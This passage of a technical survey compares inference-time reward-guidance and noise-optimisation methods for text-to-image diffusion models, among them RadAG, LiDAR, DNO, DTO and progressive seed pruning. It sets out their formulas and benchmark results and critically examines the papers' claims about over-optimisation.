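The saving depends on using a late block, with little computation left after it. SDXL is a U-Net, which shrinks the picture to a coarse grid and then enlarges it again. RadAG worked best in the middle of the network, so the gradient still had to pass through the entire enlarging half. RadAG took 39.4 seconds per image, about the same as DPS (40.0), and scored lower on both PickScore (24.56 against 24.69) and CLIPScore (26.33 against 26.69).

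DPS raised PickScore by 2.26 on SDXL with 25 steps, but by only 0.14 on FLUX.2-klein with four, probably because four steps are too few for its small corrections to add up. RadAG's large lead over DPS on FLUX.2-klein may therefore not carry over to models that use more steps.

On Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, a transformer that also ran for 25 steps, RadAG took 7.5 seconds, 27% less than DPS. Besides using the late block, RadAG saved time by sending the gradient through only one of the two runs that classifier-free guidance needs, the one with the prompt. DPS sent it through both. FreeDoM had a higher PickScore than RadAG here, 25.59 against 25.27, but took more than twice as long.

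### NoiseTilt: putting the gradient into the noise

NoiseTilt gets more reward from each gradient instead of making the gradient cheaper. Hwang, Min and colleagues (2026), in *NoiseTilt*, start from a flaw in the DPS update. An ordinary step adds random noise σ_t·ε, and DPS adds the gradient on top. The total no longer looks like noise, so the next denoiser call receives an input unlike those in its training. NoiseTilt replaces part of the noise instead:

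x_{t−1} = μ_θ(x_t, t) + σ_t · [√ρ · W(∇r) + √(1 − ρ) · ε]

W is a whitening operation that removes patterns random noise would not have, such as large smooth areas, while keeping as much of the gradient's direction as possible. The number ρ, between 0 and 1, sets the guidance strength.

The square roots keep the combined length the same as that of normal noise. For an array of 16,384 numbers, standard Gaussian noise has a length of about 128. Adding an unrelated gradient of length 64 increases the length to √(128² + 64²), or about 143. With ρ = 0.2, NoiseTilt combines a whitened gradient of length 57 with noise of length 114, which keeps the length at 128.

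The mean of the step is unchanged, as Hwang and colleagues describe it, only if the whitened gradient counts as noise. The whitened gradient is fixed for a given x_t, so it shifts the average result. If W(∇r) has the typical length of noise in d dimensions, the step adds −(d/2)·log(1 − ρ) nats to the upper bound on KL divergence. With d = 16,384, even ρ = 0.01 adds 82 nats in a single step. NoiseTilt may keep pictures in the region where the denoiser works well, but it does not keep their distribution close to the base model's in the sense of the KL objective.

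Hwang and colleagues report that NoiseTilt achieves a higher aesthetic reward than the best competing method with 25 denoiser calls instead of 500. The number of denoiser calls is a poor measure of NoiseTilt's running time, because in Jeon and Kim's timings the generator's forward passes took only 15% of that time, less than whitening alone. NoiseTilt was 20% slower than DPS on FLUX.2-klein-4B. Its real advantage is that it raised PickScore by 2.05, compared with 0.14 for DPS, which uses the same kind of gradient.

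### LiDAR: guidance from rough drafts

LiDAR, a method from Kim and colleagues, needs no backward pass. It generates a set of rough drafts for the prompt, scores them, and then steers the final image towards the ones that scored well. The drafts can come from the same model run for only a few steps or from a faster model.

The method follows from Bayes' rule. Suppose the drafts x̂₁, …, x̂ₙ are fair samples from the base model, and write the noisy picture as x_t = x₀ + σ_t·ε. The probability that x_t will become draft i is then approximately

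w_i = softmax_i(−‖x_t − x̂_i‖² / 2σ_t²)

With the rewards included, the weights become

w_i^r = softmax_i(λr_i − ‖x_t − x̂_i‖² / 2σ_t²)

The gradient of log E[exp(λr) | x_t], which is the exact guidance term for the reward-tilted distribution, then has a closed form:

Σ_i (w_i^r − w_i) · x̂_i / σ_t²

Suppose two drafts are equally far from x_t, their rewards are 0.9 and 0.2, and λ = 2. Their ordinary weights are both 0.5, and including the rewards changes these to 0.80 and 0.20. The guidance is then 0.30·(x̂₁ − x̂₂)/σ_t², which pushes the sample towards the better draft and away from the worse one. Computing it requires no further runs of the reward model or the generator, and the reward can be any score, differentiable or not.

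Kim and colleagues set λ to 5,000 in their experiments and controlled the strength with a separate multiplier. At that value, a reward difference of 0.01 changes the ratio of two weights by a factor of e⁵⁰. Unless distance outweighs the rewards, LiDAR then pulls almost entirely towards the single best draft. In this form, it resembles running best-of-N on low-compute drafts and then carefully redrawing the best one.

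The next table compares it with Universal Guidance and with DATE, a newer gradient method that adjusts the encoding of the prompt during sampling. ImageReward was the target in every case. The scores are averages over four images per GenEval prompt, and the times are for all four images on one A100.

| Base model | Method | ImageReward | CLIP cosine | GenEval | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
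| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Unguided | 0.00 | 0.271 | 42.6 | 7 |
| | Universal Guidance | 0.33 | 0.262 | 35.5 | 58 |
| | DATE | 0.36 | 0.274 | 43.8 | 33 |
| | LiDAR, 50 drafts | 0.38 | 0.278 | 47.8 | 13 |
| SDXL | Unguided | 0.72 | 0.282 | 54.5 | 42 |
| | Universal Guidance | 0.75 | 0.279 | 54.1 | 334 |
| | DATE | 0.96 | 0.283 | 57.0 | 272 |
| | LiDAR, 50 eight-step drafts | 0.99 | 0.285 | 58.5 | 98 |
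| | LiDAR, 100 one-step drafts | 1.01 | 0.285 | 59.8 | 79 |

The Stable Diffusion 1.5 rows show that a reward that accounts for the prompt is not enough to protect faithfulness. Universal Guidance and LiDAR raised ImageReward by similar amounts, but GenEval fell by 7 points with Universal Guidance and rose by 5 with LiDAR. LiDAR uses the reward only to rank drafts, so, like other selection methods, it has fewer opportunities to exploit the scorer's errors.

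Kim and colleagues' main result is that LiDAR matches DATE's best GenEval score on SDXL 9.5 times faster. At the settings in the table, the speedup is only about 3 times, because LiDAR uses more drafts there and scores higher than DATE. Memory accounts for some of the difference in speed. DATE had to generate four SDXL images one at a time because they did not fit on the GPU together with gradients, while LiDAR generated all four at once.

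Best-of-N is more competitive with LiDAR when a user wants only one picture. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, the best of four LiDAR images had an average ImageReward of 0.97 and took 13 seconds, while the best of eight ordinary images had 0.95 and would take about 14 seconds. LiDAR's advantage grows with the number of images because they all share the same drafts. With 64 images, the drafts add only about 5% to the time, and LiDAR reached 1.42 compared with 1.35 for best-of-N.

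Using more drafts can raise the reward without improving prompt faithfulness. On FLUX, going from 50 to 100 drafts raised ImageReward from 1.11 to 1.20, but GenEval stayed at about 67.

### Learning to score the noisy picture

Decoding and scoring still take half of RadAG's time. A network that predicts the reward directly from the noisy, compressed image removes the need to decode at each step, but it needs training first.

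*Stitched Value Model for Diffusion Alignment* builds such a network by using a small layer to connect the early layers of the frozen generator, which can already process noisy input, to the later layers of a reward model, which can already evaluate images. The method chooses where to join them by testing many pairs of layers and measuring how well a linear map can convert the generator's features into the reward model's. A short training run then fits the combined network to predict, from a noised image, the original reward model's score for the clean version.

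Training minimises the squared error, so the ideal result is the expected reward E[r(x₀) | x_t]. This removes the error from scoring a blurred average, but the expected reward still only approximates the true value function.

With the aesthetic predictor as the target on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, the stitched gradient raised the aesthetic score to 5.87 in 14.7 seconds per image, while DPS reached 5.73 in 54.2 seconds. CLIPScore fell by 0.4, compared with 0.7 for DPS. With CLIP as the target, the stitched gradient still lowered ImageReward from 0.95 to 0.68. A more accurate gradient therefore reduced the damage to other scores but did not prevent it, which is consistent with some of the damage coming from the reward itself.

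Training took 7 to 10 GPU-hours for each reward at 512 × 512 pixels and 24 to 32 at 1024 × 1024. The stitched model saves 36 to 40 seconds per image compared with DPS. If the two times were measured on similar hardware, the time saved matches the training time after roughly 600 to 1,000 images for the shorter training runs and 2,200 to 3,200 for the longer ones. Those are many images for one person's project but very few for a public service. Each new generator or reward needs another training run.

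*Latent Reward Registers for Diffusion Preference Alignment* (Feng, Guan and colleagues, 2026) instead adds 32 learned tokens, called *registers*, to a frozen generator. The registers collect information from the image and text tokens in the first 12 blocks of Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, but the other tokens never use them, so the generator's predictions don't change. A small network turns the registers into a score and is trained to rank noisy images as HPSv3 and ImageReward rank the clean versions. On images that were 80% noise, the combined score agreed with human choices 68% of the time, compared with 75% for HPSv3 on clean images.

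During sampling, the registers' gradient sets only the direction of the push. The size of the push is a preset fraction of the ordinary denoising step, falling from 30% at the noisiest stage to 5% in the middle and zero at the end. Most of the guidance therefore comes in the early steps, where ordinary clean estimates are least reliable.

| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | HPSv3 | ImageReward | Seconds | Peak memory (GiB) |
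|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unguided | 8.55 | 1.18 | 3.0 | 16.9 |
| Registers, HPSv3 as target | 10.70 | 1.35 | 5.4 | 17.6 |

Guiding only the first 18 of the 42 steps kept about 80% of the gain in HPSv3 and took 4.0 seconds, a third more than unguided sampling. A pipeline that decoded each estimate and scored it with ImageReward took 12.3 seconds. To test whether any push of this size would help, Feng and colleagues replaced the registers' direction with that of classifier-free guidance. HPSv3 stayed at 8.50, so the gain came from the learned direction.

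There is less evidence on the other aims. Feng and colleagues did not measure the prompt faithfulness of guided images separately, and ImageReward is a weak held-out score here because it was used in training the registers. Their FID between guided and unguided images was 65. Changing only the numerical solver, which alters individual images but hardly affects their quality, gave an FID of 40 to 47. Both figures are inflated because they come from only about 500 images, but the comparison suggests that guidance moves the images noticeably away from the base model's.

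They do not state how long the registers took to train. The training set contained about 123,000 images. If Stable Diffusion 3 Medium had to generate them at 3 seconds each, that alone would take about 100 GPU-hours, several times the total for a stitched model.

These methods can need so much training that they come close to the fine-tuning they are meant to replace. Ouyang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment of Diffusion Model and Flow Matching for Text-to-Image Generation*, train a small guidance network for SDXL-Turbo, a model that makes an image in a single step. They found that plain reward gradients either barely changed the image or, at greater strength, filled it with artifacts, so they added a training term that matches the network's gradient to images that people preferred. PickScore rose from 22.14 to 23.08, compared with 22.34 for the gradient of the clean estimate. Training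 took 92 GPU-hours, while SPO, a fine-tuning method with nearly the same scores, took 234.

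## Direct trajectory optimisation: raising one image's reward by repeated updates

RadAG and most other gradient methods adjust a picture once, on its way from noise to image. Slower methods finish the picture, score it, change the numbers that produced it and generate it again, often dozens of times. Direct trajectory optimisation (DTO) speeds this up by avoiding the backward pass through the denoiser. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Direct Trajectory Optimization for Inference-Time Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, report that DTO raises the target reward four to six times as much as best-of-10, and conclude that it does so without over-optimisation. Their measurements support the weaker conclusion that prompt faithfulness doesn't fall, but most of the extra reward brings no measurable improvement in independent scores.

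### Treating the noise as the variable

For a given prompt and sampler, the random numbers determine the finished image completely. Tang, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Inference-Time Alignment of Diffusion Models with Direct Noise Optimization*, therefore write the image as M(z), where z contains the starting noise and the fresh noise of every step. Their method, DNO, repeats four operations:

1. Generate the complete image from z.
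2. Score it with the reward model.
3. Send the gradient back through the reward model, the decoder and every denoising step.
4. Update the noise: z ← z + η · ∇_z r(M(z)).

DNO applies the reward model only to finished images, so it avoids the errors that other methods make when they score blurred estimates of the clean image. Tang and colleagues prove that small enough updates never lower the expected reward, provided that r(M(z)) is a smooth function of z. However, each update takes a lot of computation. With 50 denoising steps, it needs 50 forward and 50 backward passes through the denoiser, or twice as many with classifier-free guidance.

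Earlier methods of this kind used a deterministic sampler and changed only the starting noise. DNO also changes the fresh noise added at each step, so it adjusts about 836,000 numbers on Stable Diffusion 1.5 instead of 16,384. A deterministic sampler corresponds to one particular choice of the fresh noise, so the larger search can reach at least as high a reward. In practice, it also raised the reward faster.

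The table shows results on Stable Diffusion 1.5, with each score as the target in turn and times on one A800 graphics card.

| Target reward | Base model | Best-of-N, 10 min | DNO, 1 min | DNO, 3 min | DNO, 5 min |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aesthetic predictor | 5.37 | 6.53 | 5.75 | 7.20 | 8.59 |
| HPSv2 | 0.278 | 0.298 | 0.285 | 0.303 | 0.324 |
| PickScore | 21.11 | 22.09 | 21.25 | 23.17 | 25.13 |

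DNO scores higher after three minutes than best-of-N does after ten. Reducing the denoising steps from 50 to 20 makes each update faster, so DNO reaches an aesthetic score of 6.77 in one minute.

### Why optimised noise stops looking like noise

The denoiser learned from random Gaussian noise, but the updates do not keep z similar to that noise, and the network's predictions can be badly wrong when z differs from it. Even a z with high probability density can be unlike real noise. An array of zeros has the highest density, but real noise on Stable Diffusion 1.5 has a length of about 128 and almost never comes near zero. When Tang and colleagues used average brightness as the reward and "black duck" as the prompt, 50 updates turned the duck white.

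Their remedy is a penalty on improbable noise. It cuts the noise into m short pieces of k numbers each, usually pairs, and checks two averages. The mean of the pieces should be close to zero, and their covariance should be close to that of independent standard noise. For the mean z̄, a standard inequality bounds the probability of so large a deviation:

p₁ = 2 · exp(−m‖z̄‖² / 2k)

A similar bound, p₂, applies to the covariance. DNO then maximises r(M(z)) + γ · E[log p₁ + log p₂], where γ sets the penalty's strength and E averages over random shuffles of the noise.

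Suppose optimisation adds 0.1 to each of the 16,384 numbers in the starting noise. The noise vector's length rises only from 128 to about 128.6, which is within normal variation, so a check on length alone would miss the shift. The penalty detects it because the mean pair moves to about (0.1, 0.1), and with 8,192 pairs the bound falls to 2e⁻⁴¹, or roughly 3 × 10⁻¹⁸.

In tests with prompts such as "black rabbit", the penalty slightly slowed the rise in brightness and kept CLIPScore higher throughout. When the target was the aesthetic predictor, the penalty stopped HPSv2 and PickScore from falling.

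However, the penalty averaged over all possible shuffles depends only on which values the noise contains, not on where they are. Sorting ordinary noise from lowest to highest would produce a smooth ramp that no denoiser was trained on, but the averaged penalty would stay the same. This may be one reason Ye and colleagues found that the penalty does not remove over-optimisation. When they targeted PickScore for up to 30 updates, DNO added unnatural high-frequency patterns, and the images eventually collapsed.

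Zhai, Singh and colleagues (2025) object to any penalty on noise, because a tiny change in the noise can produce a very different image. Their method, MIRA, instead penalises an estimate of how far the denoising path has moved from the original. They compared the methods on 45 simple animal prompts with the aesthetic predictor as the target. The base model's aesthetic score was 5.37.

| Method | Aesthetic score | CLIPScore | Minutes per image |
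|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-50 | about 6.1 | 24.1 | 1.6 |
| DNO with its penalty | 9.0 | 23.0 | 5 |
| MIRA | 5.6 | 26.0 | 5 |

DNO's reward is close to the top of the predictor's scale, but its CLIPScore is the lowest of the three. One of its images for the prompt "fly" had a high aesthetic score but didn't contain a fly. People preferred MIRA's images to DNO's in 80% of comparisons, and GPT-4o chose the base model's images over DNO's 58% of the time. However, MIRA stays faithful to the prompt partly because it raises the reward only a little. In five minutes, it raised the aesthetic score less than half as much as best-of-50 did in under two minutes.

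### One-step generators make repetition affordable

Most of DNO's computation goes into sending gradients through a long chain of denoising steps. *ReNO* (Eyring, Karthik and colleagues, 2024) uses generators that produce an image in a single step, so each update needs one forward and one backward pass. Fifty updates take 20 to 50 seconds on an A100. DOODL, an earlier method that optimised noise through a 50-step sampler, took 20 minutes.

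ReNO penalises only the length of the noise, so the shift of 0.1 in the example above would hardly change its penalty. It relies more on stopping early and on adding several rewards together, since an image that exploits one reward model's errors may not exploit another's. The next table shows the effect of the reward on SD-Turbo, a one-step version of Stable Diffusion 2.1. The first three score columns come from T2I-CompBench.

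| Target reward | Colour | Shape | Texture | Aesthetic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.55 | 0.44 | 0.57 | 5.65 |
| CLIPScore | 0.66 | 0.55 | 0.66 | 5.48 |
| HPSv2 | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.69 | 5.75 |
| PickScore | 0.63 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 5.71 |
| ImageReward | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.73 | 5.61 |
| All four | 0.78 | 0.62 | 0.75 | 5.70 |

All four rewards take the prompt into account, and all improve faithfulness. ImageReward's large lead is less certain because ImageReward shares the BLIP architecture with the benchmark. On GenEval, a more independent check, the combined reward raised SD-Turbo's score from 0.49 to 0.62 and FLUX-schnell's from 0.64 to 0.72. Position prompts remained the weakest category, with scores rising only from 0.07 to 0.12 for SD-Turbo and from 0.18 to 0.21 for FLUX-schnell.

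Later work has tried to keep the noise realistic without a penalty. Hwang and Sung (2026), in *Gradient Preconditioning for Efficient and Reliable Reward-Guided Generation*, reshape each gradient before using it, much as NoiseTilt does. They split the gradient into frequencies and rescale small groups of these to the strength they would have in random noise, so no visible pattern can build up. On FLUX-schnell, 200 updates in 232 seconds raised the aesthetic score from 5.99 to 8.91. With DNO's and ReNO's penalties instead, the score reached about 7.0 and 7.1 in similar times.

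Hwang and Sung take the steady PickScore, 0.219 before and 0.220 after, as evidence against reward hacking. It does suggest that the images didn't get worse. But a gain of almost three aesthetic points should make an image much more attractive, and PickScore barely rose.

Training can also replace the repeated updates. *Learning Noise Optimization for Reward Alignment in Few-Step Generative Models* (2026) describes a network trained to correct the noise in advance. Choosing the best of 50 corrected candidates took 100 denoiser calls and matched or beat methods that used 800, but each new reward needs its own training run.

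### Changing the text encoding

Two other methods leave the noise alone and change the encoding of the text. DATE, from Na, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Adaptive Text Embedding for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, updates the prompt's encoding c during sampling:

c_t = c + ρ · g / ‖g‖

Here g is the gradient of the clean estimate's reward with respect to the encoding. Dividing g by its length fixes the size of the change at ρ, which is meant to preserve the prompt's meaning. DATE works from one clean estimate at a time, so its gradient passes through a single denoiser call instead of the whole chain.

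*ReNeg* (2024) replaces the encoding of the empty caption used in classifier-free guidance with a learned one that raises the average HPSv2.1 score (a version of HPSv2) over many prompts. The learned encoding works on any generator with the same text encoder and needs no optimisation for individual images. However, it is the same for every prompt, so it can't respond to a particular missing object.

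### How DTO avoids the denoiser's gradient

A denoising step combines the current picture with the predicted noise ε_t. In most samplers this combination is linear, x_{t−1} = a_t · x_t + b_t · ε_t, and the numbers a_t and b_t are known in advance. Working through all the steps gives the finished image as a weighted sum:

x₀ = A · x_T + B_T · ε_T + … + B₁ · ε₁

Normally the denoiser computes each ε_t from x_t. DTO treats the starting noise and all the predictions ε_t, together called the *trajectory*, as free variables. The gradient for ε_t is then B_t times the gradient of the reward at the finished image, and the backward pass goes through only the reward model and the decoder.

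Left alone, these updates would soon produce predictions that no denoiser would make. DTO therefore pulls them back after every update:

1. Generate an image normally and store the starting noise and all the predictions.
2. Move each stored quantity along its gradient.
3. Denoise again from the new x_T. At each step, compute the denoiser's own prediction ε′_t for the current picture and mix it with the stored one.
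4. Score the result and go back to step 2. After ten updates, return the image with the highest reward.

The mixing formula in step 3 is

ε̂_t = ε′_t + w_t · (ε_t − ε′_t)

with w_t = 1 − t/T in the noisier half of sampling (t ≥ T/2) and w_t = 1 in the rest. With 50 steps, the optimised prediction has a weight of 0 at the first step, 0.2 at t = 40 and 0.5 at t = 25. It then has full weight for the last 24 steps. The denoiser's new predictions have no effect there, so a program could skip almost half of the denoiser calls.

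The weighted sum also shows that every gradient in the trajectory is a multiple of the gradient at x₀. Without the pull-back, one update would therefore change the finished image by η(A² + B_T² + … + B₁²) times that gradient. This would be ordinary gradient ascent on the image with a larger step, about 200 times larger for Stable Diffusion 1.5. The denoiser can turn such an edit into a coherent image only during the pull-back.

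### What the guarantee assumes

Zhang and colleagues prove a lower bound on the reward after an update and pull-back:

r_new ≥ r_old + η‖∇r‖² − L · Σ (1 − w_t)‖ε′_t − ε_t‖ + O(η²)

The second term is the gain from the update, and the third is the most the pull-back can undo. The proof assumes that the reward is Lipschitz continuous in the trajectory, which means that the reward changes by at most L times the change in the trajectory.

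L must be at least as large as the gradient's length ‖∇r‖. The bound therefore guarantees an increase only if the weighted sum of the gaps is smaller than η‖∇r‖, the length of the update. The experiments probably don't meet this condition. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, HPSv2 rose by about 1.7 points per update with η = 0.01. If the bound's second term was about that large, the update's length was only 0.13. A predicted noise array has a length of about 128, so a gap of 1% at one early step would be too large. The average measured gap over all steps was 12%.

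Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the bound becomes uninformative when the gaps are large or the gradient is small. The bound also concerns only the target reward, so even where it holds, it doesn't guarantee that the image remains realistic or faithful to the prompt.

### Much more reward, little more faithfulness

The main experiments used HPSv2 as the target. The table shows results on GenAIBench, a set of 1,600 prompts, with HPSv2 and VQAScore multiplied by 100. VQAScore is the most direct measure of prompt faithfulness here, and ImageReward is a held-out score.

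| Base model | Method | HPSv2 (target) | VQAScore | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3 | none | 29.1 | 75.6 | 1.07 |
| | Best-of-10 | 31.2 | 77.0 | 1.26 |
| | DTO | 42.0 | 76.7 | 1.27 |
| SDXL | none | 27.5 | 71.6 | 0.73 |
| | Best-of-10 | 30.2 | 74.0 | 1.07 |
| | DNO | 32.9 | 72.5 | 0.94 |
| | DTO | 40.6 | 73.6 | 1.07 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | none | 24.7 | 61.0 | 0.05 |
| | Best-of-10 | 28.2 | 66.9 | 0.61 |
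| | ReNeg | 28.1 | 56.6 | 0.11 |
| | DATE | 27.5 | 61.1 | 0.22 |
| | DNO | 30.2 | 62.6 | 0.41 |
| | DTO | 39.2 | 67.6 | 0.62 |

On Stable Diffusion 3, best-of-10 gains 2.1 points of HPSv2 and 1.4 points of VQAScore. DTO gains another 10.8 points of HPSv2 but loses 0.3 points of VQAScore. ImageReward is practically the same for both methods. It should also have risen with such a large increase in HPSv2 if HPSv2 still measured what people want at these levels.

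DNO does worse. With Stable Diffusion 1.5, its HPSv2 score is 2 points higher than that of best-of-10, but its VQAScore is over 4 points lower. The VQAScore gap depends on the prompts, since the two methods scored nearly the same, 76.7 and 76.9, on the 400 prompts of the HPDv2 test set.

ReNeg shows the clearest trade-off between reward and faithfulness. On HPDv2, it raised HPSv2 from 23.5 to 29.1, while VQAScore fell from 70.4 to 66.7 and CLIPScore from 29.0 to 26.6. Zhang and colleagues used the encoding published with ReNeg because its version for optimising individual images was not public.

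DTO did slightly better on HPDv2 than on GenAIBench. Its VQAScore was higher than best-of-10's on all three models, but the difference was significant only on Stable Diffusion 1.5 in a paired test. The differences on Stable Diffusion 3 (85.4 against 85.0) and SDXL (84.6 against 84.3) could be due to chance. The result was more favourable on the newer FLUX.1-dev, where DTO scored 83.1, best-of-10 81.8 and the base model 80.0.

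Zhang and colleagues argue that this isn't over-optimisation, because PickScore, CLIPScore, VQAScore and ImageReward mostly hold steady or improve. Those results rule out serious damage to the average image, but they don't show that the additional reward reflects a real improvement. On Stable Diffusion 3 with the HPDv2 prompts, DTO leads best-of-10 by 1.75 points of PickScore, which under the Bradley–Terry formula means that people would prefer its image 85% of the time. Its lead of 0.02 in ImageReward implies 50.5%. PickScore is again a weak check on HPSv2, because both build on CLIP.

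The same pattern appears when the rewards are swapped. With PickScore as the target on Stable Diffusion 3, DTO beat best-of-10 by 5.5 points on PickScore, scored about the same on VQAScore (85.6 against 85.3) and scored slightly lower on ImageReward (1.22 against 1.26).

Optimising CLIPScore gave a more useful result. On Stable Diffusion 3, DTO raised it from 29.5 to 45.6, far above the 32.0 of best-of-10, surely in part by exploiting CLIP's errors. But VQAScore also reached 88.6, compared with 87.4 for best-of-10 and 85.4 for DTO with HPSv2, so even a heavily exploited reward can improve faithfulness if it measures little else. HPSv2 and ImageReward scores stayed close to the base model's.

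### What happens without the pull-back

An ablation on Stable Diffusion 1.5 with the HPDv2 prompts removes parts of the method.

| Variant | HPSv2 (target) | PickScore | CLIPScore | VQAScore | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 23.5 | 20.7 | 29.0 | 70.4 | 0.02 |
| Updates to the finished image only | 34.1 | 22.2 | 29.9 | 74.2 | 0.26 |
| DTO without the pull-back | 44.5 | 23.4 | 27.0 | 71.4 | −0.04 |
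| DTO | 40.8 | 23.4 | 30.5 | 79.2 | 0.70 |

Without the pull-back, DTO reaches its highest target reward, but the images become visibly noisy. Their FID against real photographs is 236, compared with 135 for the base model and 131 for the full method. The pull-back lowers HPSv2 by less than 4 points and raises VQAScore by nearly 8.

PickScore is 23.4 with and without the pull-back, so it did not reflect damage that was visible in the images and detectable with the other held-out scores. Its rise in the main experiments is therefore poor evidence against over-optimisation.

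Zhang and colleagues attribute the lower HPSv2 in the second row to the method having fewer variables to change. Based on the weighted sum, a simpler explanation may be step size. If the sampler is linear and both variants used the same η, the second and third rows follow the same gradient with different step sizes. A fair test would tune each variant's step size separately.

The second row also raises a doubt about VQAScore. Small edits to a finished picture raised the score by 3.8 points. Such edits are unlikely to add missing objects, so some of the increase may come from clearer rendering of what was already there.

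Most of DTO's gain in HPSv2 comes from updating the starting noise. Updating only x_T, while keeping the pull-back, achieved 81% of the gain, whereas updating only the second half of the predictions achieved less than 5%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the early steps matter more. The early terms also have larger weights in the sum that forms x₀, so updating them with the same η changes the image more.

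### Time, memory and human ratings

The next table shows the computing resources used on an H100 graphics card, again for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and the HPDv2 prompts. Best-of-10 generates all its candidates in one batch.

| Method | Seconds per image | Memory (GB) | HPSv2 | VQAScore | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 1.3 | 5 | 23.5 | 70.4 | 0.02 |
| Best-of-10 | 6.3 | 20 | 27.5 | 76.9 | 0.57 |
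| Best-of-20 | similar to DTO | not given | 28.1 | 78.0 | 0.64 |
| DATE | 16.6 | 12 | 29.2 | 72.5 | 0.34 |
| DTO | 16.7 | 11 | 40.8 | 79.2 | 0.70 |
| DNO | 427 | 18 | 33.7 | 76.7 | 0.59 |

DTO's clearest advantages are speed and memory use. It is about 26 times as fast as DNO, although the figure in the paper's text is 10 times, and it needs the least memory of the guided methods.

DTO's lead over best-of-N shrinks when their running times are closer. Going from 10 to 20 candidates cuts DTO's lead in VQAScore from 2.3 points to 1.2 and more than halves its lead in ImageReward. Generating those 20 candidates in two batches of ten should take only 12.6 seconds, and about 26 candidates would fit in DTO's running time. This comparison used Stable Diffusion 1.5, the model on which DTO had its largest VQAScore advantage on HPDv2. On Stable Diffusion 3 and SDXL, best-of-10 already had a VQAScore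 similar to DTO's, and Zhang and colleagues did not run a time-matched comparison.

Two people also rated 50 images per method from 1 to 5. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, the average rating was 3.60 for DTO, 3.31 for best-of-10 and 3.00 for the base model. DNO, ReNeg and DATE averaged between 3.33 and 3.36. On Stable Diffusion 3, the average was 4.26 for DTO, 4.14 for best-of-10 and 4.04 for the base model.

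A single rating covered both visual quality and faithfulness, so it is unclear which improved. ReNeg's rating was slightly higher than that of best-of-10 despite a VQAScore 10 points lower, which suggests that attractive images made up for missing content. Each average also covers only 50 images. If ratings have a standard deviation of one point across images, the standard error of each average is about 0.14, so DTO's lead of 0.12 on Stable Diffusion 3 could easily be due to chance.

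Repeated updates also can't supply knowledge that the base model lacks. Stable Diffusion 1.5 has learned little about Keqing, a character in the video game Genshin Impact, and DTO produced a picture of someone else for the prompt "Keqing from Genshin Impact".

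## Discarding weak candidates early to save computation

DTO uses all its computation on one image, while Best-of-N generates many images in full and keeps only the best. A search can use less computation than Best-of-N by scoring a rough preview of each candidate and completing only the promising ones. The preview is usually the clean estimate, decoded into pixels. Unlike CoDe and Feynman–Kac steering, this search never copies the surviving candidates, so it needs no fresh noise and works with deterministic samplers.

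### How much it saves, and when it works

Suppose a search starts with 64 candidates and uses 50 denoising steps. It keeps the best 16 after step 10 and the best 4 after step 25.

| Steps | Candidates still running | Denoiser calls |
|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 64 | 640 |
| 11–25 | 16 | 240 |
| 26–50 | 4 | 100 |
| Total | | 980 |

Finishing all 64 candidates would take 3,200 calls, so the search avoids 69% of them. It makes 84 reward queries instead of 64 because it scores the candidates it keeps again.

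The result depends on how well the previews predict the ranking of the finished images. The search returns the same image as best-of-64 if they predict it perfectly. If they carry no information about it, the search returns the best of four random images, which best-of-4 would produce with 200 calls.

Suppose a simpler version of the search keeps only the best of the 64 previews at step 10 and finishes that one image. This takes 680 calls, about the same as 13 complete images. If scores follow a bell curve, the best of 13 images is on average 1.67 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 64 is 2.34 above it. Choosing by preview gives an image that is on average 2.34 × ρ standard deviations above the mean, where ρ is the correlation between preview scores and final scores for the same prompt. Early discarding therefore gives a higher average score than completing 13 images only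 if ρ is above about 0.71. Keeping several survivors lowers this threshold, because clearer previews later can correct some early mistakes.

### Progressive Seed Pruning

Guimarães and Perona (2026), in *Inference-Time Scaling of Diffusion Models via Progressive Seed Pruning*, start with eight candidates, keep four after a quarter of the steps and two after half, and return the better of the two finished images. This takes as many denoiser calls as best-of-4.

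With ImageReward as the scorer, the candidate that would have finished best survived the first cut about 80% of the time and the second about 90%. Discarding half the candidates at random would keep it 50% of the time at each cut. On SDXL and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, each cut lowered the best available ImageReward by only about 0.01 on average, so when the best candidate was lost, one nearly as good usually remained.

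Guimarães and Perona also plot the correlation between preview and final scores. It rises early and is higher for ImageReward than for HPSv2 at most steps. But they calculated it over all prompts together, so it partly reflects easy prompts scoring well at both stages. The survival rates are better evidence because they compare candidates for the same prompt.

The main test used GenEval's prompts. In the last column, three people judged whether each image matched its prompt, and the majority decided.

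| Base model | Method | ImageReward (target) | HPSv2 | GenEval | Judged correct by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | none | −0.16 | 0.257 | 43.4 | 43.1% |
| | Best-of-4 | 0.66 | 0.273 | 54.2 | 59.4% |
| | Progressive Seed Pruning | 0.83 | 0.278 | 57.4 | 62.4% |
| SDXL | none | 0.43 | 0.275 | 52.9 | 53.1% |
| | Best-of-4 | 1.10 | 0.290 | 62.9 | 68.2% |
| | Progressive Seed Pruning | 1.22 | 0.294 | 64.5 | 71.3% |
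| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | none | 1.05 | 0.297 | 71.3 | 78.7% |
| | Best-of-4 | 1.34 | 0.304 | 74.7 | 83.1% |
| | Progressive Seed Pruning | 1.38 | 0.306 | 74.7 | 84.1% |

Pruning raises the target reward on all three models without lowering any other score. It improves faithfulness only slightly over best-of-4, and on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large the GenEval scores are equal. People saw only one image per prompt and method, so each difference in their judgements could be due to chance, although all three favour pruning.

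On an H200 graphics card, the extra decoding and scoring made pruning 5% to 13% slower than best-of-4. Best-of-8, which also starts with eight candidates, took 57% to 91% longer than pruning. But pruning needs memory for eight candidates at the start, and its peak use on SDXL was 13.3 GiB, compared with 8.3 GiB for best-of-4.

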